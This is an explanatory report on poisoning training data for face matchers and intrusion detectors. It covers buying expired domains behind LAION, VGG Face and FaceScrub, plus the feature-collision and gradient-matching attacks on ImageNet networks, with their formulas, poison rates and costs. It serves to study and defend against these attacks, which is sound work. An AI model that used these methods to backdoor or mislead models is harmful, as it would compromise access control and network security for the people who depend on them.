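# Poisoned training data against facial recognition and network intrusion detection

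## How face matchers and traffic classifiers learn, and how their data can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds to a machine learning system's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. The earliest known case dates from 2006 and involved software that wrote detection rules for internet worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and language models.

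Facial recognition systems that open doors and intrusion detection systems for computer networks both depend on data that outsiders can sometimes influence. Face networks learn from large collections of photographs, many of them taken from the web. Intrusion detectors learn from network traffic, and anyone who can send packets to a network can contribute to it. This raises the questions of whether somebody could contaminate a public collection such as ImageNet so that a system opens a door when shown an image of their choosing, and whether poisoned data could hide chosen traffic from a detector. The answers depend on what each system learns and from which data, so this section first explains how the systems work.

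### From the camera to the lock

A face recognition system is a chain of programs, and most of the chain does not recognise anybody. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a typical one with three separate neural networks in it:

1. A detector takes the camera image, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels, and outputs a box around each face together with five landmark points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
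2. An alignment step crops the face, then turns and scales it until the eyes sit at fixed positions. This is plain geometry, with nothing learned.
3. A liveness check, the second network, scores the crop as live or fake. Its job is to stop a person who holds up a printed photograph or plays back a video.
4. The third network turns a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that stands for the face.
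5. A matcher measures the distance between this embedding and a template, the embedding that the system stored when the user enrolled. If the distance is no greater than a set threshold, the lock opens.

When a person presents a badge first, the system compares their face only with the template for that badge (authentication, or 1:1). Otherwise, it compares the face with every template it holds (identification, or 1:n).

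The comparison itself is easy to do by hand. In the system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, built at Google, every embedding has length one, so the squared distance between two of them runs from 0 for identical faces to 4 at the opposite extreme. They illustrate it with a threshold of 1.1. Their embeddings hold 128 numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Let the stored template be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The same user comes back in poor light, and the network outputs (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). The squared distance is

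$$(0.6-0.48)^2+(0.8-0.64)^2+(0-0.6)^2 = 0.0144+0.0256+0.36 = 0.40,$$

well under 1.1, and the door opens. A stranger whose face lands at (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 1.28 away and stays outside. A second stranger lands at (0, 0.6, 0.8), only 1.04 away, and walks in.

The second stranger is a false acceptance. Schroff and colleagues define the false acceptance rate at a threshold *d* as the fraction of compared pairs of different people whose distance is at most *d*. A threshold of 1.0 would have kept the second stranger out, but it would also have turned away more legitimate users. NIST's ongoing test of 1:1 matchers uses a default rate of 0.000001, or one wrong match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, an algorithm ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350 failed to match about 1.1% of genuine pairs in a test on border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris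 ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. When a matcher with the one-in-a-million rate searches 1,000 templates, a random stranger has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching somebody.

An attacker can open the lock only if the distance between the face at the door and any stored template falls below the threshold and the face passes the liveness check.

### Training on some people, recognising others

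Nothing in the chain above requires the embedding network to have met the user before. It learned its trade on other people's faces. Schroff and colleagues trained theirs on triplets: an "anchor" photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. Training pushes the network *f* towards satisfying

$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2,$$

where α is a safety margin, 0.2 in their experiments. In words, the two pictures of one person must lie closer together than either the light or the camera angle would suggest, and closer by a margin than the anchor lies to the stranger. They used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

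The other common method trains the network as a classifier that names the people in the training collection. The developer then discards the naming layer and keeps the embedding underneath it. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) points out a mismatch in this method, since the network is trained to sort faces among known people but is later used to judge whether two unfamiliar faces belong to the same person. The remedy is to make the training task harder than it needs to be. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) gives each person in the training collection a direction in the embedding space. It counts a face as correctly sorted only if the face's angle to its own person's direction, multiplied by a whole number *m*, is smaller than its angle to any other person's. With *m* = 2, a face 30 degrees from its own person's direction must be more than 60 degrees from everyone else's. This pulls each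 person's faces closer together and separates them from other people's, and the hope is that the faces of people outside the training collection will group in the same way.

Liu and colleagues also use the standard names for these two situations, closed-set and open-set recognition. In closed-set recognition, everyone the system will have to recognise was in the training set, so the system chooses from a fixed list. In open-set recognition, the people at test time are usually absent from the training set, so the system can only compare embeddings. Recognition at an office door is normally open-set, because the supplier finished training the network before most of the staff enrolled. Enrolling a new colleague adds a template to a database without changing the network.

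Several attacks work very differently on closed-set and open-set systems. Suppose the target is an employee named Alice. In a closed-set system, "Alice" is one of the possible outputs, so an attacker who can add pictures labelled "Alice" to the training data can train the network to give that answer. An open-set network has no such output. Any labels the attacker corrupted belonged to strangers in the training collection, and after training the developer discarded the layer that assigned them. The poison has to change the embedding itself, so that two faces from outside the training data come out close together. Le Roux and colleagues object that most earlier work on hidden behaviour in face recognition tested closed-set classifiers, a setting they regard as unrealistic. A high success rate in those tests may be real but of little use to a building manager judging the risk to an open-set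 system.

### What ImageNet contains

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for research on object recognition. The name usually refers to its most-used subset, which by ImageNet's own count has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Nearly all the categories are animals or things, and only three describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. No category names an individual, so a network trained on these labels doesn't have to distinguish between people in the same category.

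In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector over the images, had crowd workers correct the results, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the total. Most belong to people who happen to be near the object of interest, such as someone sitting in a barber chair or holding a beer bottle. The researchers then blurred or covered every face and retrained a range of networks, whose accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Networks first trained on the blurred images also did about as well as the others after further training on four new tasks, one of which was recognising attributes of faces. The faces in ImageNet therefore seem to contribute little to what a network learns from it, even for a task about faces, though attributes are much easier to recognise than identity.

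Poisoned images in ImageNet cannot affect a matcher trained from random starting values on photographs of faces, as Schroff and colleagues trained theirs. Le Roux and colleagues trained their detector, liveness check and embedding network on three different collections of face images. ImageNet has a wider influence through pre-training. Developers with few labelled images of their own often take a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new task. A component of a door system built this way could in principle inherit the effects of poisoned images in ImageNet, but the collections of labelled faces are the more direct target.

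### From a connection to an alarm

An intrusion detection system inspects network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks malicious. The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst lists patterns that known attacks always contain, such as particular strings of bytes, and the system compares traffic with the list. A handwritten list has no training data to poison, but some systems generate signatures automatically from captured traffic. In the 2006 attack, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, Perdisci and colleagues fed one such system suspicious-looking connections that shared a fake pattern, and it produced misleading signatures.

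Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The system builds a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from it. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic much less accurately than familiar traffic, so the size of the error serves as the alarm signal. The weakness of anomaly detection is that it treats whatever was in the training traffic as normal.

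A supervised classifier learns from traffic labelled, typically, as benign or malicious, and sorts new traffic into the same classes. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) tested two common kinds, a neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it).

These classifiers often work from flow records, which summarize each connection in one line, rather than from the contents of packets. The fields below are the ones Severi and colleagues took from Zeek, a widely used monitoring tool, but the values are invented.

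| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Start time | 09:14:07 |
| Source address and port | 10.0.0.12, port 51544 |
| Destination address and port | 203.0.113.7, port 443 |
| Transport protocol | TCP |
| Application protocol | ssl |
| Duration | 2.4 seconds |
| Packets sent and received | 14 and 18 |
| Payload bytes sent and received | 1,830 and 21,400 |
| Connection state | opened and closed normally |

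A single line contains little information, so Severi and colleagues grouped the records into 30-second windows, separately for each internal computer and destination port. For each group they computed the sum, minimum and maximum of the bytes, packets and durations, and counted the connections by protocol and by state. If the computer in the table made two more connections to port 443 in the same window and sent 400 and 600 bytes, the classifier would receive a sum of 2,830 bytes, a minimum of 400 and a maximum of 1,830. It would not receive the three individual records, so an attacker who wants it to receive particular numbers must find real connections that produce them when combined.

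Other systems convert the traffic itself into an image instead of using summaries. This works because a byte is a number from 0 to 255, and so is the brightness of a pixel in a greyscale image. A system can take the first 784 bytes of a connection, pad with zeros if there are fewer, and arrange them in 28 rows of 28 pixels. Protocol headers and encrypted content appear as bands and speckles, and an image classifier can learn to sort the images into benign and malicious. A developer could start with a network trained on ImageNet, which is the only link, and a weak one, between that collection and a traffic detector.

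Attacks from image research may produce invalid packets when applied to traffic that has been converted into images. A slightly brightened photograph is still a valid photograph, but changing a byte in a packet header may cause the receiving computer to drop the packet. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem for summary features, where methods borrowed from image research tend to produce records that no real traffic could have generated.

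### The kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves the training data alone. For example, an attacker might pad a malicious connection with extra bytes until the detector scores it as harmless.

Targeted poisoning alters the training data and leaves the input unchanged. An attacker might pick one photograph of a dog and plant a few altered images in a training set so that the trained network labels that photograph a fish. The network still labels other dogs as dogs.

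In a backdoor attack, the attacker must both plant training examples that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later present the trained model with an input that contains it. For example, a closed-set face classifier trained on pictures of many different people in the same odd glasses, all labeled "Alice", may learn to answer "Alice" whenever the glasses appear. For a traffic classifier, the trigger could be a particular set of packet timings.

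Glasses cause some confusion because they are used in both backdoor and evasion attacks. Sharif and colleagues misled an unpoisoned face recognition system by printing eyeglass frames with a pattern computed to exploit the network. A backdoor attacker can use almost any pair, having trained the network to respond to them.

Clean-label poisoning restricts the attacker to altered examples whose labels a human checker would accept. A doctored picture of a fish, for instance, still looks like a fish and keeps the label "fish". The pictures of strangers labelled "Alice" would fail this test. Both targeted poisoning and backdoors can be clean-label. The restriction is realistic wherever outsiders supply the data and somebody else labels it. Malware researchers, for example, collect files that anyone may upload and take the labels from antivirus programs. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label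 backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

A cruder kind of poisoning can also make a model worse at everything. Its victims tend to notice because accuracy drops. A good backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the test a buyer is most likely to run will not find it.

"Adversarial training" normally refers to a defence, although it sounds like an attack on training. The developer generates evasion examples during training, labels them correctly and trains the model on them, so that the finished model resists similar tricks. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. The defence is primarily against evasion, so a supplier who advertises adversarial training is not necessarily claiming any protection against poisoned data.

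### Where the poison gets in, and how much

Bad data can enter a training set during collection, labelling or sharing. Anyone who posts a photograph on a website that a dataset draws on, or buys an expired web address that the dataset still lists, can decide what later downloads contain. Traffic data is even more exposed because a sensor records whatever arrives. During labelling, errors can come from a careless or dishonest annotator, or from an automatic labeller that an attacker has learned to fool. Research groups and companies also share copies of datasets, and if nobody compares a copy with the original, a few hundred altered records can go unnoticed.

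Attackers can also exploit enrolment, which changes the stored templates but not the neural network. An accomplice can enrol in a disguise that others will later wear. Some systems keep updating templates from new images, so an outsider can gradually shift one. Scheduled retraining repeatedly reopens all the earlier routes. For example, if a detector relearns normal traffic from the previous week's data, an attacker can try to poison it every week.

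The poison rate is the share of training examples altered or added, which is how much data the attacker must control. Papers write it in two ways that are easy to mix up. Le Roux and colleagues use a fraction, so their 0.1 means one example in ten. Severi and colleagues use percentages, so their 0.1% means one in a thousand. On ImageNet's training set, the first would be about 128,000 images and the second about 1,281. Even the smaller number is close to the size of ImageNet's largest categories, which range from 732 to 1,300 training images. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 pictures, 0.1% is five pictures.

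The usual measure of a poisoning attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often that output would occur without the attack. A 2% success rate would look like a failure in an image classification experiment, but at a door controlled by facial recognition with a false acceptance rate of one in a million, it would make an impostor 20,000 times more likely than a random stranger to get in on each attempt.

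## Buying the web addresses behind public image and face datasets

Most papers on data poisoning assume an attacker can already change the training data, and study the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could gain that ability. They examined ten public datasets published as lists of web addresses instead of pictures, and found that an outsider could take over part of each one by registering expired domain names. Three of the ten contain faces labelled with people's names, the kind of data used to train face matchers.

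### A dataset made of links

LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would fill several hundred terabytes. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, the maintainers of such collections often publish only an index, in which each line holds a web address and a label or caption. One line shown in the slides for a talk by Carlini (2023) pairs an address at a photo agency with the caption "actor arrives for the premiere of the film". To obtain the dataset, a user runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever comes back.

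The maintainer saw the images when compiling the index, but somebody who downloads the dataset three years later gets whatever the same addresses return then. The images can change while the index stays the same, which is easy to miss. Carlini and colleagues call their attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the dataset, and the attacker controls the difference.

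The simplest way to control an address is to buy its domain name, such as example.com. Domain names are leased, and the holder has to keep renewing them. When a local newspaper or fan site stops paying, anyone can register its name and serve any file from the old addresses. The buyer doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because every later download will fetch the new file. Criminals already buy lapsed domains for other purposes, including taking over email accounts tied to them. The buyer can't change an image's label, which is stored in the dataset maintainer's index.

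### What 1,000 dollars buys

The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in the ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned a response that it did not exist, and an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it. They left out names that a speculator already held, because those are slow and expensive to buy. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked down the list until they reached a budget of 1,000 dollars.

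| Face collection | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

VGG Face has the lowest percentages but offers the most photographs. An attacker could buy 0.17% of it, about 4,400 photographs, at roughly 23 cents each. The same money buys about 600 photographs in FaceScrub and 190 in PubFig. Controlling at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets would cost under 60 dollars a year.

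Older collections are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M, a set of 747 million captioned images, came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way. The team checked it that day and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some of the sites they collected from first had expired before the release.

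All three face collections are far smaller than the one Schroff and colleagues used to train their matcher. A supplier that trains only on photographs it stores itself is not vulnerable to an attacker who buys web addresses.

### A chosen picture under somebody else's name

In the face datasets, each label is a person's name, usually a celebrity's. Suppose a fan site hosted 40 photographs of an actor and its domain has since expired. Whoever buys the domain can replace them with 40 photographs of anybody, and the training program will treat them all as the actor. So although the attacker can't change the labels, they can still create wrongly labelled examples. They can do this only for people who are named in the index and whose photographs are hosted on domains that are for sale.

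That limit rules out the most direct attack on a door. An ordinary employee named Alice does not appear in VGG Face, so buying domains cannot produce training pictures labelled "Alice". Against an open-set matcher, the buyer could fill the actor's entries with their own face and hope that the network learns to place the two faces close together. This would open a door only if the actor had enrolled there. A backdoor looks more useful, since the buyer could fill the actor's entries with pictures of many people who all wear the trigger. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can place such pictures in these collections and measured what this costs, but they did not train a face network on altered data, so their work does not show what a matcher would learn from the pictures.

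### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain today affects only later downloads, so anyone still using a copy of VGG Face saved in 2016 is safe. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these old datasets from the web, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request from August 2022 onwards.

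About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. The team counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned images, these rules cut the monthly count from 2,401 IP addresses to 64. The order of the requests supported the count, because the indexes list their image links in random order and most of the visitors who passed the filter for one of the datasets, Conceptual 12M, requested the images in exactly that order.

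Across all the datasets, more than 800 downloads in six months would have included poisoned images if the team had served any. (The paper gives the monitoring period as six months in one passage and twelve in another.) The true number is probably higher, because the team didn't count downloads spread over several machines. Nobody can tell from such logs whether a request came from a student doing coursework or a company that makes locks.

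The server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error, so a downloader skipped the picture, as it would have if nobody had bought the domain. Carlini's slides include a joke version of the server's code, with a single yes-or-no setting for whether he feels evil today. If he had changed it to yes, the server would have sent a poisoned picture instead.

### Replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M

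To see what such control could achieve, the researchers simulated an attack on LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million captioned images. They replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset, then trained a version of CLIP on it. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and text into embeddings and learns to place each picture near its caption. It can sort pictures into categories without further training. The user embeds the category names as text and picks the name whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. The researchers took the category names from ImageNet but did not alter any of its images.

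The attacker cannot edit captions but can choose which captioned images to replace by buying the domains that host them. The team picked ten ImageNet categories, such as "apple", whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on cheap domains. For each category, they took 1,000 of those captions and replaced the images with copies of one unrelated picture. Buying the domains for all ten categories would have cost at most $1,000. The network went through the whole dataset 32 times, so it was trained on the unrelated picture paired with the word "apple" about 32,000 times. After training, it assigned six of the ten pictures to the category the attacker wanted.

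A second group of ten harmless pictures was added to the training data with captions that the index marked as unsafe. The sexual-content filter used by the image generator Stable Diffusion would then have blocked nine of them.

The attack on each picture required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset, or one image in 408,000. This result should be treated with some caution because it rests on ten pictures per goal and a single training run. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten is about 26% to 88%. To save money, the team planted all twenty pictures in the same run, so they altered up to 20,000 images in total, or about 0.005%. A developer who deletes duplicate images after downloading would remove nearly all of the poison in this form, though an attacker could get around that by cropping or recolouring each copy.

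An attack on a door camera would differ from the simulation in two ways. The network in the simulation had to misread the same picture it had trained on, whereas a door camera takes a new photograph each time. The budget also buys far fewer pictures in a small collection. In FaceScrub, 1,000 dollars buys about 600 photographs, spread over whichever names the expired sites happened to host, although this is more than 2,000 times the share of the dataset used per picture in LAION-400M.

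The swapped pictures did not have to match their captions, because nobody checks hundreds of millions of images by hand. The experiments on ImageNet-trained networks in the next section address the separate problem of making poisoned images that a human checker would accept.

### The search for earlier attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains years before the study. To check whether someone had, the team looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now returned different images.

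The researchers had the original files for CC-3M and checked domains that hosted more than ten of its images. When they compared how the images looked, one domain fitted the pattern. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded the images.

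LAION-400M was harder to check because the original files no longer existed. The team compared embeddings and found that about 183 million of its images had changed in some way by August 2022. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is weak evidence that no attack took place, because they did not inspect most of the changed domains. They also report no such search of the face datasets, where a few hundred replaced photographs would matter more.

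The paper also describes a second attack, on datasets made from periodic copies of a live website. Wikipedia's copying schedule is public and predictable, so a vandal can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the change will stay in that copy even if editors reverse it on the site within the hour. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles. The attack is mainly a concern for language models.

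### Why a hash stops the attack, and why users skip it

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and there is no known way to construct a second file with the same one. If the maintainer saw the image *x* and published its hash *H(x)*, a user who receives the file *x′* keeps it only if

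$$H(x')=H(x).$$

A buyer of the domain can return any file they like, but the only file that passes is the original.

Of the three face collections, FaceScrub came with hashes, PubFig added them in version 1.2, and VGG Face had none. Neither FaceScrub nor PubFig had an official download program, so users relied on scripts that other people had written. The researchers tried the six most popular scripts for each of these two collections and found only one per collection that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but the PubFig script left this to a separate program that users had to remember to run.

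Checking hashes also discards much good data. Website owners often resize and recompress pictures, and every such change breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have excluded almost two thirds of the available pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values to pictures that look alike, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes one, but attackers can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

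After the team's warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes, and the team added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The maintainers of LAION-400M also made their hashes optional, according to Carlini and colleagues, "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". A hash can only show whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. The original LAION-400M files are gone, so its hashes presumably describe a later download, and checking against them would not detect anything an attacker had planted before then.

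The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The authors replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted the paper. The reviewers are right that the remedy is old, but few users of FaceScrub and PubFig checked the hashes, which suggests that publishing them achieves little unless the download program checks them automatically.

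### How ImageNet reaches its users

ImageNet started out much like the link-based collections. Its creators sent category names to image search engines and had crowd workers check the results, according to *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). The project does not own the pictures, and ImageNet's *News and updates* describes its work as compiling a list of web images for each category. For years there were two ways to get them. *ImageNet*, a University of Central Florida page, explains that anyone could have the thumbnails and web addresses, while students and researchers could get the original images under certain conditions.

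The address list for the Fall 2011 version was a 335-megabyte file, and volunteers wrote programs, such as *imagenet downloader* (2016), to fetch the pictures at those addresses. Thirteen years before Carlini and colleagues published their study, Alexander Sorokin replied to a forum thread started by Ivan (2010), a researcher from Trento. Sorokin wrote that visual signatures would be a welcome way to confirm that an address still led to the image the annotators had seen.

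ImageNet's official site now delivers the images themselves. It provides the full collection to users who log in and accept its terms, and the subset of 1,000 categories is on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. For its object detection challenge, ImageNet publishes an MD5 checksum, an older kind of hash, beside each archive. An attacker cannot change a picture inside an archive by buying a domain. This is also true of traffic datasets that researchers upload as files, though those datasets have other weaknesses.

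Many developers, however, do not use the current official version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 networks in a popular software library that were pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, which has up to 21,843 categories. Only one was trained on the version that the official site offered at the time. Another 24 were trained on the Fall 2011 version, which the site had withdrawn, and 38 on in-house versions from Google or Microsoft. Unofficial copies of the 2011 version are easy to find. *Imagenet Full (Fall 2011 release)*, a listing on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents, offers it as a single 1.31-terabyte archive. Buying domains would not let an attacker change the contents of such an archive, but whoever packed it could have altered anything in it, and a user can rule that out only with a checksum from the original source.

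An attacker who buys domains can therefore tamper only with copies of ImageNet that somebody rebuilt from the 2011 address list. How many of the addresses on that list are on domains for sale is unknown, because Carlini and colleagues did not include ImageNet in their measurements. Alsudais (2025), in *Training Vision AI Models with Public Data*, tested a random sample of 1,037 of the addresses and found that 537 of them (51.79%) no longer worked in December 2023, up from 47.55% in May 2021. An attacker still could not take over many of these dead addresses, because more than half of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, and an address there still belongs to Flickr after a user deletes the picture.

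### Link lists since 2023

Later counts for other datasets also measure dead links rather than domains for sale. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, found over 20% of the content missing across 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses. For DataComp, a newer family of captioned-image datasets, *LEMoN* (2024) reports that 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest set were still available in November 2024. *LEMoN* presents a method for finding images that do not fit their captions, and some of the mismatches it found arose because pictures at working addresses had changed after the index was made. Such a filter might also catch a crude swap like the one in the LAION-400M simulation.

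Lists of links are still widely used. CommonPool, the 12.8-billion-entry index behind DataComp, had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025, according to *How do data owners say no?* (2025). *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download from 941 million DataComp addresses that was still under way in April 2026. Some newer collections store the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this partly because other people can change what a link returns, and it can do so because its pictures are free of copyright. A collection of faces stored this way would still have the privacy problem.

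Download programs have become better at rejecting broken files, but these checks do not detect replaced images. *Theia* (2026) describes a new downloader for Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs still available only as a list of addresses. The program discards incomplete downloads and error pages returned as images. A complete photograph from a domain's new owner would pass both checks.

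## Making a network trained on ImageNet misread one chosen image

Crowd workers checked ImageNet's labels, so a poisoned picture in ImageNet, unlike those in the LAION-400M simulation, should look like what its label describes. In 2018 and 2020, two overlapping groups of researchers worked out how to make such pictures. Both attacks are targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the trained network to give one unaltered photograph, the target, a particular wrong label.

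### A dog with the features of a fish

All the layers of an image classifier except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's features. The last layer draws boundaries between categories in the space of those numbers. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this, called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a fish, *t*, to come out as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, *b*, and search for a poisoned image *p*:

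$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here *f(x)* stands for the features of image *x*. The first term is the distance between the poison's features and the fish's, so making it small moves the poison close to the fish in feature space. The second term is the distance in pixels from the original dog photograph. It keeps the picture looking like a dog, so a labeller correctly labels it "dog". The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

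A developer then retrains only the last layer on a set that includes this picture. Because the features can't change, the picture stays almost exactly where the fish is in feature space, and the network has to label it "dog". It can do this only by moving the boundary, which usually puts the fish on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on InceptionV3, a public network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and the attack always worked. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice.

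The 100% success rate is due in large part to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% in general. The attacker also needs to know the frozen layers exactly, but this is easier because many developers start from the same few public networks.

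### Why retraining every layer defeats a single poison

When the developer retrains all the layers, the network can also get the poisoned image right by adjusting its early layers until the image's features look like those of its own category again. The target stays where it was and keeps its correct label. Shafahi and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten categories. The boundary barely moved, whereas it had turned by 23 degrees on average in the dog and fish experiment.

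The attack blended a faint copy of the target image, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images. The network could not easily find features that separated all 50 from the target, so training moved the target along with them in feature space. The network then misclassified a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The faint copies are sometimes visible, and the network started from trained weights, which made the test easier for the attacker than training from random weights would have.

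### Matching the gradient

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked networks trained from random starting weights. Their method targets the training process instead of the features. During training, a program repeatedly computes a gradient, which lists how fast the error would grow if each weight increased. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

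An attacker who could put the target into the training set with the wrong label would get its gradient into the process directly, and the network would learn the mistake. A labeller would catch that. Geiping and colleagues instead alter other pictures, all correctly labelled, so that their combined gradient points in the direction that the mislabelled target's gradient would have. Write *g*<sub>t</sub> for the gradient of the target with the false label, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(Δ<sub>i</sub>) for the gradient of training image *i* after the attacker has added the small change Δ<sub>i</sub> to its pixels. The attacker chooses the changes to minimise

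$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\left\langle g_t,\ \sum_i g_i(\Delta_i)\right\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\left\|\sum_i g_i(\Delta_i)\right\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths, which vary too much during training to match.

Take an invented network with only two weights, and let the target with the false label have the gradient (3, 4). The attacker controls two images with gradients (1, −2) and (3, −1), which add up to (4, −3). The cosine is

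$$\frac{3\cdot4+4\cdot(-3)}{5\cdot5}=0,$$

so the loss is 1. A training step on these images does nothing for the attacker. Suppose that small changes to the pixels turn the gradients into (1, 2) and (3, 1). The sum is now (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the loss is 0.04. A step of size 0.01 moves the weights by (−0.04, −0.03), which lowers the error on the attacker's goal by about 0.04 × 3 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.24. Neither image has the target's gradient on its own; only the sum has to point the right way.

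The attack alters only pictures from the category that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. The program starts with random changes and improves them over 250 steps, cutting back any that exceed a fixed limit. It does this eight times and keeps the best result. At every step it also randomly shifts, crops or flips the pictures, because developers do the same during training to vary their data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate against such developers from 32.5% to 91%.

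The attacker computes the changes for one finished network, but the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through many other states, so the changes may not work on it. Geiping and colleagues consider the angle between the gradient of the training error on the poisoned data and the gradient of the error on the attacker's goal. They prove that if this angle stays below 90 degrees and the steps are small enough, every training step on the poisoned data also lowers the error on the attacker's goal. They do not prove that the angle stays below 90 degrees, but when they measured it during training on CIFAR-10, it did so on the poisoned data and soon went above 90 on clean data.

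### Ten targets on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues randomly chose ten target images and a false label for each. They wanted networks to classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, a burrito as a plunger and a jackfruit as a spider web, for example. For each target image, they made one poisoned dataset and trained one new network on it. In their main example, they altered 0.1% of the training images and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see even beside the original. This was enough to compromise ResNet-34, a common network with 34 layers.

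The smaller ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label 80% of the time when the researchers altered 0.05% of the images, within the same limit of 8. That is eight successes in ten cases, with one network per case, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. They also attacked ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and VGG-16, with 0.1% of the images and a looser limit of 16, and report that the results carried over to other popular networks. Making the poison took less than four hours on graphics processors. It required no training, because the attacker can download an already trained network and use it to compute the gradients. The researchers estimate that the best earlier method would have needed more than 500 days.

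The attack can also work when the victim uses only part of the poisoned collection. All five test runs succeeded with a random half of it, and three of five succeeded with 30%.

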